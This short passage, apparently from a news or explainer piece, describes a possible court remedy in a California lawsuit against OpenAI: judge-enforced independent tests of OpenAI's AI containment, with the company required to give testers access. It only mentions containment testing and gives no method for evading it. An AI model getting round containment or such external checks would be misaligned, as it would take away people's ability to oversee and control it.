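If California wins, the court could order independent tests of OpenAI's containment as part of the remedy. OpenAI would then have to give the testers access, and a judge could enforce it.
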